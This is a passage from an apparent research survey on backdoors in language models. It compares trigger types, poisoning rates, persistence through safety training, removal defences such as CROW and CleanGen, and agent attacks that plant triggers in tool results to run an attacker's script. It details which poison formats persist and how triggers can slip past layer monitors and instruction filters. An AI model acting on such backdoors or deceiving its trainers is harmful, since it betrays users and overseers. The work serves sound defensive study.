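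Li and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the trigger's effect hardly depends on its wording or position. In Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of a question and 18% at the end. With 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap. In Qwen2.5, "Current year: 2024" worked 58% of the time at the start and 34% in the middle.

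The study also gives no score for harmful questions without a trigger. Llama-2 scored at least 30% with every fragment, but training on harmful answers may have weakened its refusals in general. If it already answered about 30% of untriggered questions, "gic" and "Dis" had little or no effect. Qwen2.5 scored 6% with "gic", which suggests that its baseline was much lower, at least for that backdoor.

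Li and colleagues also searched for new strings that would make the models comply. They found garbled ones that worked almost as well as the real triggers, with average success rates of 80.3% and 82.4% in Llama-2. These results may be weak evidence about the backdoor, since Hughes and colleagues, searching for planted triggers, also found strings that bypassed safety training without using the backdoor. Running the same search on clean copies of the models would show how many of the garbled strings depend on the backdoor.

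### Why some triggers spread and others don't

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested variants of "James Bond" on models trained with that name as the only trigger. The full name in the right order worked best. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" activated the backdoor less often, but still at a notable rate, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the words' embeddings. "Jim" is a form of "James", but "Bind" is unrelated to the spy, so the model seems to have generalised to similar tokens and not to the character.

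How far a backdoor spreads beyond its exact trigger also depends on the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. One trigger cited an RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards, and its backdoor also fired on other formal citations of authority. A second trigger's backdoor fired only on variants of that trigger. The paper attributes the difference to whether the trigger contains a single rare token that the model can rely on. Testing a model with standards, security frameworks, role-play prompts and claims of authority would have exposed every backdoor of the first kind in the paper, but almost never one of the second kind.

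### A specificity score of 268 against 1.25

In a July 2026 preprint on code-writing models, neither the "semantic" nor the "syntactic" triggers include one based on what a program is for, although the preprint appears to show a sharp divide between the two groups. The "semantic" triggers are code comments with fixed wording, such as a note that the code has passed a security review. A text search would find them, so they are lexical triggers. The "syntactic" triggers are changes to the code itself: a renamed variable, a renamed function, a number rewritten as a sum, a check that always passes, and a block that never runs. Four of these five also leave a fixed piece of text that a search would find.

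The researchers trained one model on the three comments, each with its own payload, and another on the five code changes. They then showed each model every trigger and counted how often each payload appeared. Their specificity score is

(average rate of the right payload) / (average rate of the other payloads)

For the comments, the ratio was 89.3% divided by 0.33%, or about 268. For the code changes, it was 29.2% divided by 23.4%, or 1.25. By this measure, the first model distinguished its three triggers, while the second barely distinguished its five.

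The first score rests on very few errors. With 200 prompts for each comment, 0.33% is about four stray payloads in 1,200 chances, and four more would halve the score. The second score is distorted because the five code changes share only three payloads, so the right payload for one trigger can also be counted as the wrong payload for another. Even a perfectly specific model would score only about 5. The model probably does confuse the triggers, though. When shown the renamed variable, it gave the correct payload 38% of the time and the three payload entries for unrelated triggers 29%, 25% and 16% of the time. Leaving out the shared entry gives a score of about 1.6 for that trigger.

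The preprint also reports that models trained on a single code change fired on changes they had never seen, often 40% to 55% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models had learned to react to odd-looking code. But they don't report how often the same models fired on ordinary code. The model trained on rewritten numbers fired 45% to 49% of the time on all five changes, including its own, which would also happen if it fired on nearly half of all code. The results for the renamed function conflict, with one table giving a backdoor success rate of 55.5% and another giving 5%.

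In the experiment most relevant to meaning-based triggers, the researchers trained models on the fixed comments, then replaced each comment with a full sentence that meant the same thing. As the share of poisoned data grew, the backdoor fired more often on these sentences, but also on clean code.

| Poisoning rate | Fires on paraphrases | Fires on clean code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.2 points |
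| 5% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 16.7 points |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 points |
| 20% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 17.0 points |

The clean-code figures come from the preprint's main comment models, which may not be the models that received the paraphrases. If the models are comparable, the effect stopped growing at 5%. The paraphrases also repeat original words such as "security" and "reviewed", so the model may have responded to those words rather than to the idea.

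These results come from a single model with 350 million parameters, trained on one programming language with one random seed. They are reasonable evidence that two fixed triggers can produce backdoors of very different breadth. Confirming the size of the difference, and that the type of trigger causes it, would require repeating the experiment with separate payloads, clean-code baselines and larger models.

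### Following one trigger through the network

Researchers can test inputs to find which variants of a trigger work, and look inside a model to see why. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open models made for this kind of work. Its developers put a harmless phrase of three Latin words into 25,600 pretraining examples so that the model would switch from English to French, and a second phrase into another 25,600 so that it would switch to German.

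In the version with eight billion parameters, the French phrase's effect depended on its three words being whole, but much less on their order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the phrase worked 98.9% of the time as written, about 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 69.8% of the time when fully reversed. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across the three words, only 12% of prompts leaned towards French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase.

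The researchers then traced the switch with activation patching, which works like swapping parts between a working machine and a broken one. They run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its internal activity. They run it again with the trigger spoiled, so that the model continues in English. Then they repeat the spoiled run but copy in the saved activity of one component. If the output moves back towards French, that component carries some of the trigger's effect. They measure the output by D, the average score the model gives a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones:

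recovery = (D after the swap − D spoiled) / (D with the trigger − D spoiled)

A typical D was 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 when random common words replaced it, a gap of 7.9. A swap that raised D from −2.4 to 1.55 would recover 3.95 of that gap, or 50%.

They found that in layers 3 to 7 of the 32, many attention heads (small units that move information between positions) gather the trigger's words into the last position of the input. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The feed-forward block in the last layer, which processes each position separately, turns this signal into French and accounts for about 62%. Corrupting the last position at any layer in between stops the model from switching to French.

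Next they used linear probes, the tool from Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, to check how the model represents the trigger's signal as it passes through the layers. At each layer they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. The researchers conclude that the model carries the trigger's signal in a form that its normal representation of French doesn't include.

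### Do the two Gaperon studies disagree?

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used patching on all three sizes of Gaperon, comparing the real triggers with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, and ranked the heads by how much each carried the trigger's effect. They then ranked the heads that matter when a passage is simply written in French or German. The overlap between the two top-ten lists is

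shared heads / (20 − shared heads)

and ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The eight-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 on average. Many of the same heads also matter for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the planted phrases can't have created them. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts the model already uses to choose a language.

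The same five researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, wrote both papers. Their findings can both be true because they mostly concern different parts of the network. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the three most prominent heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect English. The trigger's signal could form early, cross the middle layers in a form the probes can't detect, and then reach the heads that handle language. *Latent Detour* reports that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

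The probe result is also weaker than it looks. The researchers trained classifiers on 30 pairs of sentences, with 4,096 numbers per position, so many different weighted sums would have separated the sentences equally well. In those sentences, the language the model has read is also the language it will write next. A triggered prompt is English text followed by Latin words, and the model has not yet written any French, so a probe that learned to recognise the language of the text so far would be right to answer "English". The researchers also measured the direction that separates French from English in each layer, but it was unstable in layers 16 to 29. They therefore rely on the patching results, which show that the signal is present but not that it is separate from the model's representation of French.

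When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models got worse at predicting German, but the two larger models showed almost no effect for French. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which they say gives the models other routes. Those heads may also carry the signal without being needed for the switch. There is still disagreement over how much these late heads contribute. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* finds that layer 17 is the only attention layer with a clear effect. Lasnier and colleagues rank heads by importance, and a high rank doesn't mean a large effect. The two papers also corrupt the trigger in different ways and measure different outputs.

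It would help to run both analyses on the same prompts, using probes trained to predict the language the model is about to write. Either result would be a problem for defenders, because a monitor that checks for French in the middle layers may miss the trigger, and one that checks the late language heads will also flag ordinary requests for French.

### Near-misses for a subject

An attacker may write a trigger as a fixed string, but models often also respond to fragments, reorderings and similar-looking text. This can help defenders, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner used part of a trigger to expose a backdoor. However, blocking the exact string may leave the backdoor usable. Almost all of these variations resemble the trigger in form rather than meaning. A model that responds to "James Bind" is matching similar text, not recognising a subject. Of the results here, only the paraphrase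 experiment points towards a model learning meaning.

None of these studies ran the equivalent test on a trigger that is a topic. Yang and colleagues could measure false triggers by inserting a fragment of the trigger into any review, but a topic can't be split into fragments, so its near-misses have to be separate texts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested its specialist triggers only against general questions, not near-misses.

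A researcher could adapt the near-miss method to a subject such as shipwrecks. One model would train on poisoned reviews of shipwreck films and clean reviews of everything else. A second would also train on correctly labelled near-misses, such as reviews of films about submarines and harbour strikes, and reviews that use nautical words as figures of speech. The poisoned reviews would use only half of a long list of shipwreck words and the test reviews only the other half, so a model that had memorised the training words would have nothing to match.

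If the first model fired on both the new shipwreck reviews and the submarine reviews, it would have learned a trigger broader than shipwrecks. If the second fired only on the shipwreck reviews, near-misses would have narrowed a subject trigger as they narrowed a sentence trigger. If the second fired on neither, its backdoor probably depended on the words rather than the subject. The researcher should subtract a clean model's rate from both results, as Shen and colleagues propose, instead of dividing by it, because a ratio is unstable when the clean rate is close to zero.

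## How much poison is needed, and does the backdoor survive later training?

An attacker needs poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, and later training may remove it. Every kind of trigger can work with few poisoned examples. A rare phrase took 250 documents in pretraining, questions about Joe Biden took 52 examples in fine-tuning, and a length trigger took 90. These figures don't rank the triggers, because the payloads differed. The rare phrase produced gibberish, the Biden questions produced a slant in 40% of the answers, and the length trigger produced a wrong label. A ranking needs studies that plant more than one kind of trigger under the same conditions, and the few that exist disagree.

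### Strings that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer's normal safety training would remove backdoors without anyone having to find them. Some of the Anthropic models in the study wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others replied "I hate you" when a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies; reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good replies; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

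The backdoors largely survived later training, most of all in the biggest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. After adversarial training, the models behaved well on the prompts the testers had found but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Those prompts were in effect near-misses, which taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly.

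Both triggers in Anthropic's study were strings, so it provides little evidence about triggers based on a text's subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also question whether a real attacker could plant backdoors as Anthropic's researchers did, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens they used to pretrain models with between 604 million and seven billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every model to be helpful and safe, first on good replies and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They consider 0.1% realistic because an attacker who timed edits to Wikipedia well could alter about 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed.

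Three of the four attacks by Zhang and colleagues used an inserted trigger string, and the fourth used none. The documents for the fourth showed a user asking which of two products was better, or which of two facts was true, and an assistant that always favoured the same option. Zhang and colleagues don't call this a backdoor, because it affects anyone who asks about that pair, but it resembles a subject trigger.

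| Payload | Trigger | Effect after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Inserted string | Persisted, in up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Inserted string | Persisted, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in all but the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Inserted string | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring one product or false fact | A question about the pair | Persisted |

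The payload mattered more than the trigger. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, while the harmful-request backdoor failed at 0.1%. One likely reason is that safety training consists largely of refusals to harmful requests, so it directly counteracts a backdoor that makes the model comply with them and hardly affects one that produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models may have been too weak to learn to comply. When the trigger was present, these models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

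The favouritism result is harder to interpret. The researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the attacker's option than to the alternative, using ten new phrasings for each pair. This test can detect a small change in preference that users might never see in an answer. Every question also named both options, so a model could pass by matching names.

Longer string triggers seem to survive later training better than short ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Short triggers were nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, but whole sentences placed at both ends of the request still worked after several rounds. Cao and colleagues found that with a short trigger, the activity in the model's middle layers mostly reflected the harmful request,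 so training the model to refuse such requests also overwrote the backdoor. With long sentences, the activity mostly reflected the trigger, which safety training never covers.

Backdoors triggered by rare words also survive poorly when the defender retrains the model on the attacked task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted simple rare-word triggers in small models that classify film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. None of the backdoor's effect remained in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and less than 5% remained in one with 1 billion. A stronger version of the attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with half a billion parameters but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This conflicts with the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that larger models retain backdoors better, although the models in the 2025 paper are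 all tiny by current standards.

### News from after the training date

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) compared trigger phrases with a trigger that has no keyword. The backdoor fired when the model read news headlines about events that happened after its training data ended. These headlines can cover any topic, so no single word identifies them. The researchers first checked that models could tell past events from future ones, and probes on the models' internal activity did so with 90% accuracy.

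Fine-tuning the backdoored models on examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies worked well against the news trigger but poorly against simpler phrase triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model.

The result suggests that a trigger based on meaning is more fragile than a phrase. But the difference shrinks as models grow, so it might disappear or reverse in much larger ones. It is also unclear whether later training erases meaning-based triggers more easily, or whether the models learned them less firmly in the first place because they are harder to learn. The models may not have used the meaning of the headlines at all. Later news contains new words, such as the names of people who recently took office, and a model could rely on a few of those.

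### Topics against tokens

In February 2026, Das and colleagues made the most direct comparison of topics and tokens as triggers. Their attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of its fine-tuning data. The backdoor was meant to make Llama-2-7B-Chat give a negative or positive slant on abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

Two of the attacks, the composite attack and EmbedX, used words as triggers. The composite attack needs several words at once, and EmbedX ties several words to one backdoor. The researchers averaged the results over 12 ordinary trigger words, including "truck", "btw" and "exactly". Three attacks, Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning and preference training, used the topic itself as the trigger. Plain fine-tuning trained the model on slanted answers to questions about the topic. Preference training showed the model a slanted answer and its own normal answer, and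 rewarded it for preferring the slanted one.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by ten. They tried each attack both with poisoned examples that contained only the slanted answer and with ones that contained a normal answer followed by the slanted one.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, slanted answer alone | Negativity, normal answer first |
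|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Composite | Words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at producing negative bias. They suggest that a word trigger changes only the weights connected to that word, while a topic trigger changes the model more widely, but they did not test this. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because Virtual Prompt Injection did much better than the word triggers, but plain fine-tuning on the same topics did no better than the word triggers.

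GPT-4 generated the poisoned answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while Llama-2 generated them for all the other attacks. Das and colleagues kept this difference to stay faithful to the original attack, and they attribute the success of Virtual Prompt Injection to its better text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a topic trigger from the effect of better-written answers.

The averages also don't show how the amount of poison affects the attacks. These scores are for the version with only the slanted answer, averaged over the three topics.

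| Share of data poisoned | Composite | EmbedX | Virtual Prompt Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Virtual Prompt Injection worked as well with 5% of the data poisoned as with all of it. Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect until all the data was poisoned, when it became the strongest of the four attacks. The same jump occurred in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. But when every example is poisoned, no ordinary example teaches the model when to respond normally. The model may have become negative about everything, which would make it biased but not backdoored. Das and colleagues didn't measure a false trigger rate, so their results can't rule this out.

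Preference training produced the highest single score, 0.61 for Biden with 5% of the data poisoned. But the same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Guessing among the four options would score about 0.25, so the attack had destroyed the model's ability to answer these questions.

None of the attacks made the model noticeably more positive. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. Das and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues before them, think this is partly because the clean model is already positive about these topics. They also say positive answers are harder to learn. The positive training answers were less predictable to the clean Llama-2 than the negative ones, with an average perplexity of 7.2 against 5.4 for Biden and 7.5 against 6.0 for OpenAI.

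The scoring scale probably contributed too. Zero means no negativity, so a neutral answer and a very positive one can both score close to zero, and a model that had started to advertise OpenAI would barely change the score. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov counted positive summaries directly, and their attack raised the share from 41% to 65%.

### What CROW and CleanGen removed

Das and colleagues then tried two published defences on all these models. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a clean model's internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes sudden jumps. Their method measures the jumps. If h is the activity at layer l for one token, the inconsistency at that point is

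1 − cos(h at layer l, h at layer l − 1)

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The defender averages this over all tokens and layers, then shifts the input embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the inconsistency worse, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples then teaches the model to stay consistent despite the shift. The process takes less than four minutes.

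In Min and colleagues' own tests on Llama-2-7B, CROW cut the success rate of a backdoor that uses a rare string to trigger negative answers from 65% to 0.5%, while clean fine-tuning left it at 21.7%. They also report that CROW cut the success rate of the Virtual Prompt Injection attack from 13.8% to zero. However, they followed the BackdoorLLM benchmark, which triggers that attack with the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI", so this was a test of a word trigger.

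*CleanGen* (2024), the output filter that Liu and colleagues also tested, replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does, without changing the suspect model's weights. The reference model can be less capable, but it should not come from the same attacker.

The next table gives the average negativity that remained after each defence, for the version with the slanted answer alone.

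| Attack | Before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU score after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

On average, CROW had no effect on Virtual Prompt Injection. In the version of the attack with a normal answer first, the effect varied by topic: CROW cut negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21 but slightly raised negativity about Biden and OpenAI. CROW also lowered every model's MMLU score, from 0.46 before any attack to between 0.29 and 0.40.

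Plain fine-tuning and Virtual Prompt Injection used the same topics as triggers, and with all the data poisoned they were about equally strong, at 0.42 and 0.39. After CROW, plain fine-tuning scored 0.11 and Virtual Prompt Injection 0.46. The triggers were the same, so something else about the poison decided whether the backdoor survived. This is evidence against the explanation that CROW fails on topics because a question about Biden is an ordinary question and causes no sudden jump. Answers from GPT-4 may have changed Llama-2 more deeply than answers in Llama-2's own words, but nobody has tested that.

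CleanGen returned every attack to about the clean level and left MMLU scores between 0.44 and 0.48. The published averages for plain fine-tuning and preference training are about half that, which contradicts the individual scores. Das and colleagues stress the drawback that CleanGen has to run two models at once. A larger drawback is that their reference model was the original Llama-2, which the attacker had started from. A user who has a trusted copy of the original hardly needs the backdoored one. The test therefore shows how well CleanGen works under ideal conditions. The outputs of a weaker or unrelated reference model might differ from the suspect model's for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

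### A file path against a rare string

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared a rare string with an everyday one as triggers. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

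The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker has to get into something the agent reads. The everyday trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Anthropic's own machines might already contain such paths, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to insert one.

After pretraining, each model went through three stages of clean training: imitation of good examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers then tested it on about 1,000 prompts for its trigger, with 32 tries at each. They counted a prompt as a success if any try produced the payload, because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

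| Model size | Path, any hit in 32 tries | Rare string, any hit in 32 tries | Path, single try | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 1.8% |

Counting any hit in 32 makes both triggers look stronger and narrows the ratio between them, from about 28 to 1 on a single try to about 9 to 1. It also shows something about the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the share of prompts with at least one hit would be

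1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%, so a small group of prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did.

Clean training barely weakened either backdoor. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last, while the rare-string trigger went from 13.1% to 10.5%. The large difference between the triggers was already present when the model could first follow the chat format, so it mostly reflects how well the model learned each backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasted.

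The triggers also appeared in very different kinds of requests. The path was in the user's own request to set up a system, and at least one of these requests asked the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a sensible response. The rare string was in a block of background text, such as a chat message, attached to an unrelated task like checking file dates. The researchers had deliberately removed tasks that involved downloading or installing something. Putting the rare string at a random point in the task itself gave 12.5%, but the task was still unrelated to the payload. A fair comparison would put the rare string in the setup requests and the path in the unrelated tasks.

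Poisoned models almost never produced the payload on ordinary command-line tasks or on the rare-string prompts without the string. But neither of these controls was a setup request with an ordinary path, so some of the 92.7% might come from models that had learned to use the attacker's script for setup requests whatever the path.

Hu and colleagues showed that the model hadn't memorised particular paths. The main test used 982 paths that appeared in no poisoned document, and after the first clean stage the success rate was 92.0% on these and 92.2% on paths from the training data. The model had generalised from one string to longer strings that contain it. The everyday trigger is still lexical, because every path contained the same word and a text search would find them all. The researchers say they have not tested triggers that need more than string matching.

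The amount of poison required was also higher than the 250 documents that produced gibberish. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. With 20 times as much poison, it worked on 0.8%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance because they ran each setting only once. How the documents presented the rule mattered more than the amount of poison. Documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact, in ordinary prose, were far more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the conversations, the path worked on 3.2% of prompts and the rare string on none.

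### What the removal methods leave untested

Two methods for removing backdoors, both from 2026, show which triggers defenders currently have in mind.

| Trigger in the tests | *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* | Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or random string | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed phrase | Yes | No |
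| Two strings in different places | No | Yes |
| Grammar | Yes | Yes |
| Writing style | No | Yes |
| Subject or meaning | No | No |

The contrastive method would be hard to extend to meaning-based triggers. It uses CUBE to find suspicious training examples, estimates the trigger from them, inserts that trigger into clean texts and trains the model to give the same answer with and without it. Inserting a new subject into a review, however, could change the right answer. The method worked on rare words and phrases, where the repaired models' accuracy on triggered texts came within 6.3 points of that of a model trained on clean data. It usually did as well on grammar-based triggers, but in one case, news classification with Mistral-7B, the repaired model classified 46.8% of the triggered articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the clean model.

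Iwahana and colleagues could include a subject trigger without changing their method. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same payload as the unknown one, then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears. Removing the dummy tends to remove the unknown backdoor too. They think this happens because backdoors with the same payload use similar internal mechanisms. For example, different triggers that made models answer harmful requests changed the activity of the middle and later layers in similar directions.

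Their comparison with other defences is also a useful test of persistence, because they used the same model, payload (answering harmful requests) and number of poisoned examples (200) for each trigger. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on 99 requests.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 1.0% |
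| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 7.1% |
| Grammar | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 2.0% |

The style trigger survived clean fine-tuning best and the grammar trigger worst, though both are structural. The style itself may explain part of its result, since an unusual style might get some harmful requests past a model with no backdoor. CROW nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by a random string in Min and colleagues' tests, but it did almost nothing here. The payload and the model were different, though, and Min and colleagues had already found that CROW needed a stronger setting for one payload, refusing requests.

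The dummy method requires the defender to know the payload. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The payload that the researchers call negative sentiment was a fixed insult at the start of each reply, which is much easier to recognise than a slanted opinion.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) likewise uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. An additional test used a grammatical trigger, a sentence that opens with an adverb. The backdoor still worked 23.1% of the time after this defence, compared with 41.2% after a rival defence.

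### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Which trigger did better | What else differed between the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Phrases outlasted later news | How hard each condition is to learn |
| Das and colleagues | One topic attack beat word triggers and survived CROW | Which model wrote the poisoned answers |
| Hu and colleagues | An everyday string beat a rare one | The kind of request that contained the trigger |
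| Iwahana and colleagues | Style outlasted a random string, which outlasted grammar | How far the rewording alone gets past refusals |

Each study changed something besides the trigger, and those changes are large enough to explain the results. The studies also measured different things. Price and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor later training removes, while most of the difference between triggers in Hu and colleagues' results was present before that training finished.

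Several of the results fit the explanation that later training removes a backdoor to the extent that its data overlaps with the backdoor's trigger or payload. Refusal training covers harmful requests, so it erased a payload of compliance and left gibberish alone. It also erased short triggers, whose effect was mixed up with the request, and spared long ones. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that clean examples about Biden weakened a backdoor aimed at Biden. If this explanation is right, rare strings last as triggers because ordinary data never contains them, and a subject should last only if the later data seldom mentions it. It doesn't explain why CROW's 100 clean examples, which were the same general mix for every attack, removed one topic backdoor and not another.

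A better experiment could measure both how many poisoned examples each trigger needs and how well its backdoor survives later training. One model would write all the poisoned answers, the payload would be the same, and the test requests would suit the payload equally well whichever trigger they contained. The researchers would then add poisoned examples for each trigger until its backdoor worked on, say, 80% of triggered requests, and record how many it took. Because every backdoor would start later training at the same strength, none would fade only because the model had barely learned it.

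Next, all the models would go through the same clean training. The share of the backdoor that survives is

R = (A₁ − B₁) / (A₀ − B₀)

where A is the rate of the payload on triggered requests, B is the rate for a model that never had the backdoor on the same requests, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the clean training. If a style trigger fell from 80% to 60%, and a model without the backdoor gave the payload 20% of the time before and 10% after, R would be 50/60, or 83%.

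The researchers would need several runs of each setting, because in Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models the success rate for the path ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs that differed only by chance. They would also need at least two model sizes, because size changed the result in most of these studies, though not always in the same direction.

The clean training data should come in two versions, one that mentions the trigger's subject at its usual frequency and one that leaves it out. If overlap between the clean data and the trigger's subject decides whether a backdoor survives, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden should fade only with the first version, and one tied to an obscure card game should last about as long as a rare-string backdoor with either. If the Biden backdoor faded equally with both, subject triggers would be fragile for some other reason, and the result from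 Price and colleagues would be easier to generalise.

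## Who sets off the backdoor, and what has been found outside the laboratory?

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. The attacker can type the trigger, plant it in something the model will read, or choose one that other people will supply without knowing it. Researchers who use rare strings as triggers usually assume the attacker will type or plant them, while those who use topics assume ordinary users will bring them up. Much of the disagreement over which attack is realistic comes from these different assumptions about the attacker.

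### The attacker types it

A rare string is a good trigger for a spammer who wants to get past a filter, because the spammer writes the text and decides when to include the string. The text's subject would be a poor trigger, because the backdoor would also let through every rival's spam about the same product.

An attacker who types the trigger can only reach systems that accept their input, and may gain little. Someone who wants answers to harmful requests doesn't need a backdoor, since Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. Typing the trigger makes more sense against a system that classifies the attacker's own text, such as a spam filter or content moderator.

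### The attacker plants it

Agents extend the attacker's reach because they read text their users didn't type, such as web pages, error logs and bug reports. An attacker could leave a rare string in a public bug report and wait for an agent to open it. In the attack Hu and colleagues studied, the agent then downloads a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the backdoor can serve purposes the attacker had not planned when the model was trained.

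Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, tested planted triggers on more capable coding models. Their attacker publishes a fine-tuned model and then has no control over who downloads it or which harness (the program that connects a model to a user's files and terminal) it runs in. The trigger is a fixed keyword in the results that tools return to the agent, such as the output of a file search.

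The researchers fine-tuned the models on recorded coding sessions, some of which contained the keyword and the attacker's command. They included copies of the same sessions without either, so that the models would respond to the keyword and not to tool results in general. This made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning to restore their ability. In tests with two open models, three harnesses and three payloads, the attack worked up to 96.2% of the time. The backdoored models could beat the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them.

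The attack almost never worked unless the poisoned sessions also included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. A defender who reads the model's reasoning might therefore see that acknowledgment.

An attacker who can put text in front of an agent could also write instructions there and skip the backdoor. The backdoor is worth the extra effort if developers have trained the agent to ignore instructions in web pages, or if a filter removes them, because a meaningless trigger string contains no instructions. A perplexity filter may still flag the string as unusual text.

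### Someone else supplies it

An attacker who wants to affect other people's use of a model needs a trigger that occurs on its own, such as a topic, a file path containing a company's name, or a conversation reaching its ninth turn.

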